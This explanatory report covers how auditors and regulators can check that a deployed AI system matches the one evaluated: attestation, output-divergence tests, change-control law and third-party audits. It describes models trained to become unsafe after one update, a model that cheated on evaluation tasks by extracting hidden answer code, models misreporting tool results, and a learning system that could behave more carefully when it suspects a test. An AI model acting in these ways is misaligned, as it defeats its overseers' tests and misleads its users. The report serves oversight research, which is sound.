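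Apple already offers attested inference to the public. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that each server attests all the code it can run, and that Apple publishes the measurements in a log from which it can't remove an entry unnoticed. Before sending a request, the user's device automatically checks that the server's attestation matches a release in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only matching servers can decrypt it.

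Apple built the system to protect privacy, and its attestation doesn't refer to any safety evaluation. The model files have the same protection against tampering as the code, but Apple's promise to publish measurements is about code. The device also sends the choice of model and the inference settings with each prompt, so measuring the server doesn't show which were used.

One of the privacy features would also be useful for evaluations. Software assigns requests to servers without receiving the sender's identity, and an outside company hides the sender's internet address. This makes it hard to give auditors a better version of the system than everyone else gets.

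Outsiders can check less of the system than the public log suggests. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues had to switch off a security feature on a Mac to send their own prompts, because Apple offers no public API. They confirmed that the devices use the published protocol, but the servers didn't behave quite as the published source code implied. According to that code, a server verifies the signature on an access token sent with each request. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still answered, so the check didn't appear to be switched on.

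Even a correct attestation may not show which configuration ran. It links the running server to a compiled program, but outsiders can't match that program to its source code, because Apple publishes only part of the code and its builds are not reproducible. Settings may also change while the program runs. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as copied on the site ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on services that accept new configuration at runtime. If the attestation doesn't cover such a setting, the same attested program can behave in two different ways.

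Researchers can download each release and run it on their own Macs, but Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* mentions only demonstration models for this purpose. Dittmar and colleagues had to compare the real model's answers over time to learn whether it had changed, as they would have with any other hosted model. They concluded that it stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new model in January.

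In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip as the foundation of this version, so attested inference in production no longer depends on Apple's chips. Users of this version have to trust three more hardware makers.

### Why repeating a request gives a different answer

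A verifier who checks a deployed system by resending a user's request to the evaluated model, kept on a trusted computer, will usually get a different answer, even if the two configurations are identical. One reason is random sampling, which the verifier can rule out by setting the temperature to zero or using the same seed.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU adds millions of numbers for each token, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many users' requests it is processing together (the batch). In models that send each token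 through only some of their parts, other people's requests can also affect which parts a token goes through.

These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they sometimes change which one the model picks, and from then on it is continuing a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. Cai's group compared several API services with local copies of two small models and found that the answers never matched exactly across 100 prompts at temperature zero.

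Engineers can write the software so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch. The same request then always gives the same answer on one type of hardware, so a verifier only has to run it once and compare the answers. But most companies use several kinds of chips and their own faster software, so a verifier has to allow for some rounding differences.

### How DiFR checks an answer

DiFR stands for "divergence from reference". Its main version, Token-DiFR, requires the provider and the verifier to use the same seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and picking the highest total:

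*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* the temperature and *g*ᵢ the random number. With the same seed, the provider and the verifier get the same random numbers, so only differences in the model's scores can lead to different choices.

The verifier feeds the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, instead of writing a new answer, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. The divergence is the verifier's highest total minus its total for the provider's token. If both chose the same token, the divergence is zero. In an invented example, the verifier's totals are 5.4 for "dog", 5.3 for "cat" and 2.1 for "fish". If the provider's answer has "cat", the divergence is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it has "fish", the divergence is 3.3, which is hard to explain unless something about the model or its settings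 was different.

The verifier averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with the average for honest runs on various chips. When both sides run the same configuration, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens per setup. They measured how well the scores separated faulty setups from honest ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. For weights compressed to 4 bits, Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens, less than a page of text. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Token-DiFR also caught a provider that adjusted the temperature to disguise compressed weights. That adjustment defeats a simpler check based on how probable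 the answer is on average.

The results were weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. For the largest model, this made the normal variation wide enough to hide both a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and a bug that picked randomly between the two most likely options for 1% of tokens. When the verifier used the same kind of chip and software as the provider, it could detect both within a few thousand tokens.

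A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed samples of the model's internal state instead of its text. It detected 4-bit weights after two tokens and doesn't need a shared seed, but the provider has to record and send the samples. It also can't show that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run it through the right model and send valid samples.

DiFR is far more sensitive than tests that use only the answers, but the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the provider's method of choosing tokens. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with inside access has all of these. The auditor would also need the hidden reasoning, because each token depends on everything before it. DiFR's tests did not cover speculative decoding, which relies on a small draft model and which OpenAI uses with GPT-5.6 Sol.

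Customers of open models can already use Token-DiFR without a seed by sending requests at temperature zero. This would expose an honest mistake, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one otherwise.

Whether a verifier can detect a change in reasoning effort probably depends on how the provider sets it. If the provider writes the effort level into the model's prompt, a verifier who replays the answer with a different level should find many mismatches. If the software instead cuts the reasoning off at a limit, every token up to that point would match, and a single forced stop could have too little effect on the average to be noticed. The main experiments didn't include either case.

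### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider would first publish a commitment to the weights, much like the hash of a hidden system prompt. Each answer would then come with a proof that the committed weights, run on this input, produced this output. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a provider could also prove that the settings stayed within declared limits, which would directly guarantee a minimum reasoning budget.

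Proving every answer takes too long for ordinary use, at least on the figures that Karvonen and colleagues collected in November 2025. One system took 2,646 seconds, or about 44 minutes, to prove a single token from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Another, called zkLLM, took 803 seconds per token for the version with 13 billion parameters, the largest model in their comparison. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens takes more than 18 days. They estimate another 23 days for commitments, although a provider whose weights don't change should be able to reuse one. Faster methods may have appeared since, but they would have to be enormously faster to prove every answer from a much larger model.

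A provider could still prove which configuration produced a few answers, chosen at random after it had sent them. Even this would be slow, at 18 days per answer, and the provider would have to commit to its records before the answers were chosen so that it couldn't replace an awkward one.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A bad test still gives a bad result when it runs inside an enclave, even if the result is perfectly attested. In the Cambridge prototype, the same compressed model gave toxic answers to 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of the prompts in three setups, and the researchers attributed such differences to random sampling. The 2.4% figure was signed, but the signature doesn't make it more precise. Users also can't judge questions that are kept secret, so they have to rely on the auditor and the regulator who approved them.

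A provider might also run one attested server for auditors and ordinary servers for everyone else. Apple's devices prevent this by refusing to send data to a server without a valid attestation. If the user's software doesn't require one, an auditor could collect answers from randomly chosen customers. If 299 answers all came with valid attestations, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all answers lacked one. Server attestations also don't cover requests that never reach those servers. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices proofread text with the local model but send it to Private Cloud Compute for a summary, without telling the user which model they used.

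The hardware itself may have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on secure processors, including one that makes the processor treat one piece of memory as two. When researchers find a flaw in the enclave's software, verifiers can stop accepting attestations that list the faulty version. A flaw in the chip is harder to fix, and a stolen signing key would let an attacker produce false attestations that look genuine.

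Attestation also gives little protection against a provider that controls the whole process, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out. Apple, for example, designs the chips used in its data centres, writes the software and issues the servers' certificates. To make its attestation more credible, it has an outside observer monitor the checks on new servers. Apple (2026) also published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's claims about its controls over server setup between May 2025 and April 2026. Trust in the hardware therefore rests partly on an ordinary audit of people and procedures.

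Settings sent with each request are the hardest to verify. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code sent Anthropic's servers a lower effort value, a shortened history and later a new system prompt. Even if those servers had been attested, the measurement of their software and weights could have stayed the same. To detect such changes, the signed record for each answer would have to include these inputs, as the record in *Attestable Audits* already includes the prompt, and someone would have to compare them with what the evaluators had tested.

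Some models also adjust how long they reason, as Opus 4.6 has done since February 2026. An attested limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens therefore doesn't show whether an answer used 300 or 30,000. If the test questions were easy and never took more than 5,000, a 30,000-token answer is outside the range the evaluators observed, even though every hash matches. A provider could add the reasoning token count to each signed record so that auditors could measure how often real use exceeds the tested range.

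## Rules for changing a system after assessment

A hash can prove that a configuration has changed, but someone must still decide whether the change calls for a new assessment. Medical device regulators have developed the most detailed rules for this decision. Newer AI laws in Europe, California and New York rely on broad terms such as "substantial modification", and none clearly settles what a provider must do when it changes a model's default thinking time.

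### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many medical devices, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. They generally need a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for makers of AI software, who often improve it by retraining it on new data. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA authorise changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

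FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan, which the FDA's August 2025 edition under the same title keeps:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically and whether every device will get the same ones.
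- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and deliver it to users. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, of all the changes together, and of the effect one change may have on another.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make any listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the result and doesn't release the change.

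The manufacturer decides under the ordinary rules whether a change outside the plan needs a new submission. A minor change may need only an internal record. A change that the plan lists but the manufacturer tests by a different method probably needs a new submission, because plans cover only changes that would otherwise have required one.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to the FDA, departing from the plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device, and the agency can seek a seizure or a court order.

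### Two invented devices

The FDA illustrates the process with hypothetical devices. One is intensive-care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

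The manufacturer retrains the model and runs the tests in the protocol. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer updates the label, informs users and releases the new version. In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new submission, even though the device has improved, because the plan contains no tests of prediction.

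The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. For example, suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies, the permitted loss is two percentage points, and each update loses 1.5 points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, every update would pass, and after four updates the device would detect only 84%. If it compared each version with the original, the second update would fail because it is three points down. But if an earlier update had raised the detection rate to 95%, a new version at 89% would still be within two points of the original. Only a comparison with the most recent version would reveal the six-point drop.

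Another of the FDA's examples is closer to a change in reasoning effort. An imaging system highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient, and under its plan the manufacturer may speed up detection only if accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer makes processing 20% faster, finds that accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original and releases the change. A provider could adopt a similar rule for thinking time. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, it accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed. If it had published a minimum level of performance, users would have known how large a decline it was prepared to accept.

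Change control plans are harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a patient monitor, which has one function and a few measures of success. A chatbot has many uses, and a plan can set pass marks only for behaviour that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed most of its tests, and a plan containing the same tests would probably have allowed it.

### The EU AI Act

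The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

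Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, Article 43(4) doesn't count changes as substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

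The documentation must explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes, so it resembles an FDA plan. But the FDA has to approve planned changes beforehand, whereas for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment itself and doesn't need a regulator to approve the changes in advance.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", another phrase the Act doesn't define.

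General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate rules since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, additional tools or more inference compute. Higher reasoning effort increases inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses to answer. A company making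 such a material change deliberately must complete the new risk assessment before release.

Signatories must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This gives them a regular chance to notice when small changes have added up, even if no single change was large enough to require an update.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

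The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Outsiders can then criticise the threshold, but two companies could treat the same change differently and both comply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to closely match California's law, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models, so it is open to interpretation in much the same ways.

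### One change under each rule

Suppose a provider changes a product's default reasoning effort without changing the weights. The table shows whether this triggers a duty to reassess the system or report on it.

| Rule | Lower default | Higher default |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, if the device's plan covers effort | Clearly no new submission if the tests pass | Clearly no new submission if the tests pass |
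| FDA, if it doesn't | Undecided; depends on the effect on safety and effectiveness | Undecided, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Clearly no duty yet; later undecided, unless the provider planned the change | The same |
| EU code of practice | Undecided, but probably no update | Undecided; an update is likely if the new effort goes beyond the tested range |
| California's SB 53 | Undecided, but probably no report | Undecided, but probably no report |
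| New York's RAISE Act | Clearly no duty before 2027; then as in California | The same |

Under the AI Act, whether a change requires reassessment depends largely on how it affects accuracy. Providers of high-risk systems must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. If a hiring tool's stated accuracy is 92%, a fall to 85% at lower effort makes a strong case that the change has affected its compliance, while a fall to 91.8% makes very little case. The provider has to run tests to find out how far accuracy has fallen, so it must do part of a reassessment before it knows whether one is required.

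The company that sells the hiring tool may not have made the change itself. If it uses another company's model through an API and doesn't specify the effort level, that other company can alter the high-risk system by changing the default.

Under the code of practice, raising the default effort level matters less if the provider has already tested the model at its highest level, because the change only leads more people to use a setting whose risks the safety report already covers. Adding a new level above any the provider has tested closely matches the code's example of increased inference compute. Lowering the default rarely makes a model more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it could change the model's tendencies, which the code also covers.

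In California, a developer that changes a default can argue that it hasn't modified the model, because the law defines frontier models by how developers train them and changing a default involves no training. A critic could reply that a "version" of a model includes the settings it runs with, but the law's wording doesn't clearly support this. In any case, the law is about catastrophic risks, so a developer could make its product noticeably less reliable at everyday work without approaching that kind of harm.

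### Whether a clean test can survive an update

Changes to the weights raise a harder problem. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, an ICML paper by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), argues that no black-box test can guarantee that a model will still behave well after its next update.

They start from a set *O* of forbidden pairs, each made up of a request *x* and an answer *y* that the model must not give. A model *f* with weights *θ* is statically aligned if

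*f*_θ(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *O*.

The developer then trains the model for one step on a set of examples *V*:

*θ*⁺ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*),

where *L* measures the model's error on the examples, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest and *α* is the size of the step. The model is robust to *V* if it stays aligned after one such step, whatever the step size.

The theorem states that, under mild conditions and for any non-empty *O* and *V*, a statically aligned model need not be robust. Even an auditor with unlimited queries can't tell a robust model from a fragile one, because two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers now but respond very differently to the same training.

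A toy model with two weights shows how this happens. It multiplies its input by both weights, so *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, *w*₁ is 0.01 and *w*₂ is 100. Both models return their input unchanged, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

Now train each of them once on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the correct answer is 0.9. Both models answer 1, an error of 0.1. With squared error as the measure and a step size of 0.1, training reduces each weight by 0.01 times the other weight:

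Model A: *w*₁ = 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and *w*₂ = 0.99

Model B: *w*₁ = 0.01 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.99, and *w*₂ ≈ 100

Given the input 1 again, model A returns 0.98, slightly closer to the correct answer, and model B returns about −99. Yet each model's weight vector moved by about 1% of its length, so the size of the change did not indicate its effect.

In the actual proof, the two weights are matrices, *W*₁ and *W*₂. Bakman and colleagues replace them with *A*⁻¹*W*₁ and *W*₂*A*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. The product stays the same, so all the model's answers do too. They show that one can choose *A* so that the model gives a particular forbidden answer after the update. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

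The proof assumes that the network produces a single number, training uses squared error, and the update changes only the last two layers. It also requires that the examples in *V* leave some error to correct and aren't wholly unrelated to the forbidden request. Most importantly, whoever chooses *A* must know the update in advance. The theorem implies that a fragile model exists for every update, not that every model is fragile.

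### Fragile language models

Bakman and colleagues also built fragile versions of two small open language models. They trained each model by rewarding safe answers with its current weights and harmful answers after a simulated update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They then carried out one real update of this kind. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

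| Measure | Original, before | Original, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to AdvBench requests | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Safe answers to HarmfulQA requests | 96.6% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 42.7% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Leak score for private facts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the update, the fragile versions would have passed an ordinary safety test. Afterwards they answered most of the harmful AdvBench requests, gave false answers to trivia questions and revealed facts they had appeared to forget.

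Whether the hidden behaviour appeared depended on the kind of update. Other Alpaca examples triggered it almost as strongly, and examples from another set of general instructions cut safe answers on AdvBench to 22.3%. But after an update on school mathematics problems, the fragile Llama still gave safe answers 92.3% of the time. The method also failed with a step one tenth as large, because the model gave safe answers to only 54% of AdvBench requests even before any update, and a tester would have noticed the problem.

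Bakman's group made these models fragile on purpose and doesn't claim that ordinary training often does this. The original models' safety scores barely changed in most of the tests, which is somewhat reassuring. The danger is greater for a company that fine-tunes a model from a source it doesn't trust, because the supplier could have prepared the model to fail.

### What should trigger a new test

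The result counts against triggers based on the size of an update. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, for example, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This threshold may be a sensible way to divide legal responsibility, but it wouldn't be a safe rule for deciding when to test. One training step on 32 examples uses a tiny fraction of that computing power, and a change in reasoning effort involves no training.

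A threshold for changes in behaviour works better because it depends on tests of the updated model. Repeating AdvBench on the fragile Llama after the update would have revealed the problem. An FDA plan has the same advantage, since the FDA approves the testing method in advance, not the results. The theorem doesn't apply to changes in reasoning effort, which leave the weights the same. A provider can test every level it plans to offer before it changes the default.

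Testing after every change can require a lot of data, though. Suppose the manufacturer of the patient monitor wants to confirm that an update hasn't lowered its sensitivity from 90% by more than two percentage points. If it tests the old and new versions on separate sets of real emergencies, it needs about 3,500 emergencies for each version to have an 80% chance of confirming this, assuming the two are equally good. A provider that adjusts its product several times a week can't repeat every evaluation at this scale.

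The delay can also cause harm. If someone finds a prompt that makes a model write working malware, users are better off with a new filter today than with a thoroughly tested one next month. But the new filter might also block legitimate security work. A provider could release an urgent fix after a short test, complete the full evaluation within a fixed period and keep the previous version ready in case it has to reverse the change. The FDA likewise suggests that manufacturers consider when they would return a device to an earlier version.

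Loose triggers have the opposite fault, because a provider can make many small changes that each fall below the threshold. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of test prompts, and this rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each week. Detecting one week's change would take more than 300,000 prompts per version. After 20 weeks the rate would be 4%, and a comparison with the evaluated version would detect the difference four times out of five with about 1,100 prompts per version. The provider therefore has to save the evaluated version, or at least its answers, and keep comparing new versions with it.

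A workable rule could build on Abraham and Bucknall's proposal to fully re-evaluate a system after a large shift in its behaviour. Every change to the weights, prompt, filters or effort level would trigger a short test comparing the changed system with the evaluated version, using new prompts each time. A full evaluation would also follow if the provider added tools or a level of effort beyond the tested range, or if a fixed period had passed, even if the answers had barely changed.

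### Systems that learn while in use

All of these triggers assume that changes happen at particular moments. In continual learning, however, a system adjusts its own weights as people use it, so it may never have a fixed version to test. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that developers of current language models instead freeze the weights before release and deliver later updates separately. In January 2026, the post estimated that large-scale continual learning was still fairly far off for the most advanced models.

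Continual learning changes a model's weights, unlike the memory features in today's chatbots. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, software has added a stored note to the text the model receives, and deleting the note removes the information. Nobody knows how to remove a harmful behavior from a model's weights as reliably.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals and say they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that complying usually satisfies people. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less often, although nobody has attacked it. It might also learn new hacking techniques from legitimate researchers, or overwrite some of its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything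 else it has learned.

A provider can't list in advance everything that a system will learn if it keeps learning in use, so a change control plan has to set limits on the result of that learning. The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the automatic changes. If each hospital's copy will learn from its own patients, the plan must also explain which local conditions justify differences between copies. Two hospitals could then have the same product with different weights, so a test of one copy would be weaker evidence about the other.

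The EU's exemption for pre-determined changes would cover a high-risk system that learns within the limits its provider described. It is less clear whether the exemption would still apply if the system stayed within those limits on every documented measure but got worse at something the provider didn't measure.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several safeguards, none of them fully developed. Regulators could require detailed logs of what a system has learned and a new evaluation whenever it drifts too far from its tested state. Developers could keep the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. Checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals are intact might also reveal damage before its answers change, but current methods for studying those mechanisms assume that the model does not change.

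A system that learns from every conversation also learns from its tests, so frequent testing may make it better at passing them without making it safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy and discarding it afterwards. That wouldn't help if the system had already learned from its users to behave more carefully whenever a conversation looked like a test.

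## What auditors with inside access can verify

Rules on re-evaluation work only if someone checks that providers follow them, and providers hold most of the evidence. An auditor with inside access can read the change records, inspect the settings on the servers and question the staff. By December 2026 several organisations had some access of this kind at OpenAI and Anthropic. They have mostly used it to study how capable or dangerous the models are, rather than to check that customers get the configuration that evaluators tested.

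### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that OpenAI had removed its guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users can't see. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

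METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its own harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and it believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

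METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Testing the final checkpoint is better than testing an early one because the findings then apply to the weights that customers get at launch. But METR's post describes no check that the API served the same checkpoint OpenAI later released, so readers have to trust OpenAI that it did. Readers can also learn little from the findings about ChatGPT's filters, system prompt and routing. The findings became partly outdated on 6 August, when OpenAI updated Sol in ordinary chat but left the previous version in Codex.

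The railfree version differed from the product on purpose. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside tests of hacking ability use custom configurations with lowered safeguards. These tests measure what the model could do, not how the public version ordinarily behaves, so their results shouldn't be used to compare tested and deployed behaviour.

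METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. The two sides informally agreed that the review would look only for confidential information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, and the post contains unflattering findings about cheating and concealed misbehaviour. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

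### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. The paper recommends that audits avoid "configuration drift", the error of treating a test of one configuration as a test of the deployed system without establishing that the two match and will continue to match.

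| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Does it show that the audited system is the deployed one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | No; the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Yes, for the systems sampled, if the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Yes, with continuous monitoring, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
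| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes, even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

METR's evaluation of Sol looks closest to level 1, which also consists mainly of API access to several versions plus limited internal information. An auditor at that level could test a model thoroughly without learning that customers were getting a different one.

At level 2 the auditor verifies the match. One method is to check the deployed product for a statistical signature, a pattern in the model's answers. Outsiders can run similar tests, but an inside auditor has a trusted copy to compare with. A signature of the model alone would not be enough. In the spring of 2026, Opus 4.6 would have matched its signature through Anthropic's API while Claude Code was sending it lower effort values and shortened histories. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify the surrounding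 system too, and a signature taken through Claude Code itself would have been more likely to reveal the change.

At level 3 the auditor monitors the company's models and deployments continuously, and a certificate loses its status automatically when something important changes. Level 4 adds attestation, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and unannounced inspections. Brundage's group considers neither level feasible yet. For now it wants every developer of advanced AI to undergo at least a level 1 audit, and the leading companies to move up to level 2 soon.

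The group also wants each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, along with the changes that would require a new review. But it acknowledges that nobody has agreed on how large a change should count. (Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could expect work from more auditing, which is a reason to treat the cost estimates and the recommendations as partly those of a supplier.)

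A company can also pass an audit of its best-behaved product while a riskier one goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues mention previews for partners, versions trained for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor who exactly matches the main chatbot's configuration learns nothing about these other systems.

### Comparing forecasts with real use

Matching configurations is an indirect way to check whether a system behaves as it did in testing. OpenAI has tried a direct way: it predicts how often a new model will misbehave before releasing it, then counts how often it does in use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* covers four deployments, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

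The researchers used the method that OpenAI later applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. A grader model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the rewritten answers. After the new model's release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with it. The table gives the rates per 100,000 answers for five of these kinds.

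| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts for the three newer models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

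The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive when compared with a simple baseline, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better than the baseline in eight of 11 cases.

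The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this about 21 times as often as predicted. To find out why the forecasts missed, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the mix of conversations were the same, any remaining gap must have come mainly from differences between the test environment and the live service. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

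This is the clearest measurement of how much a mismatch can matter when the model stays the same. OpenAI's own researchers, with full access, got some rates badly wrong when they tried to reproduce the live service, probably because their software for generating answers differed from the production software. OpenAI had not made a secret change, and it has since fixed the problem. An outside auditor who rebuilds a provider's configuration from documents could easily make similar mistakes.

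Rates of misbehaviour also changed during a single deployment. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Users may have asked for different things, but OpenAI also updated the system prompt during these periods, and the data can't separate the two causes. A forecast that is accurate in the first two weeks may therefore not stay accurate.

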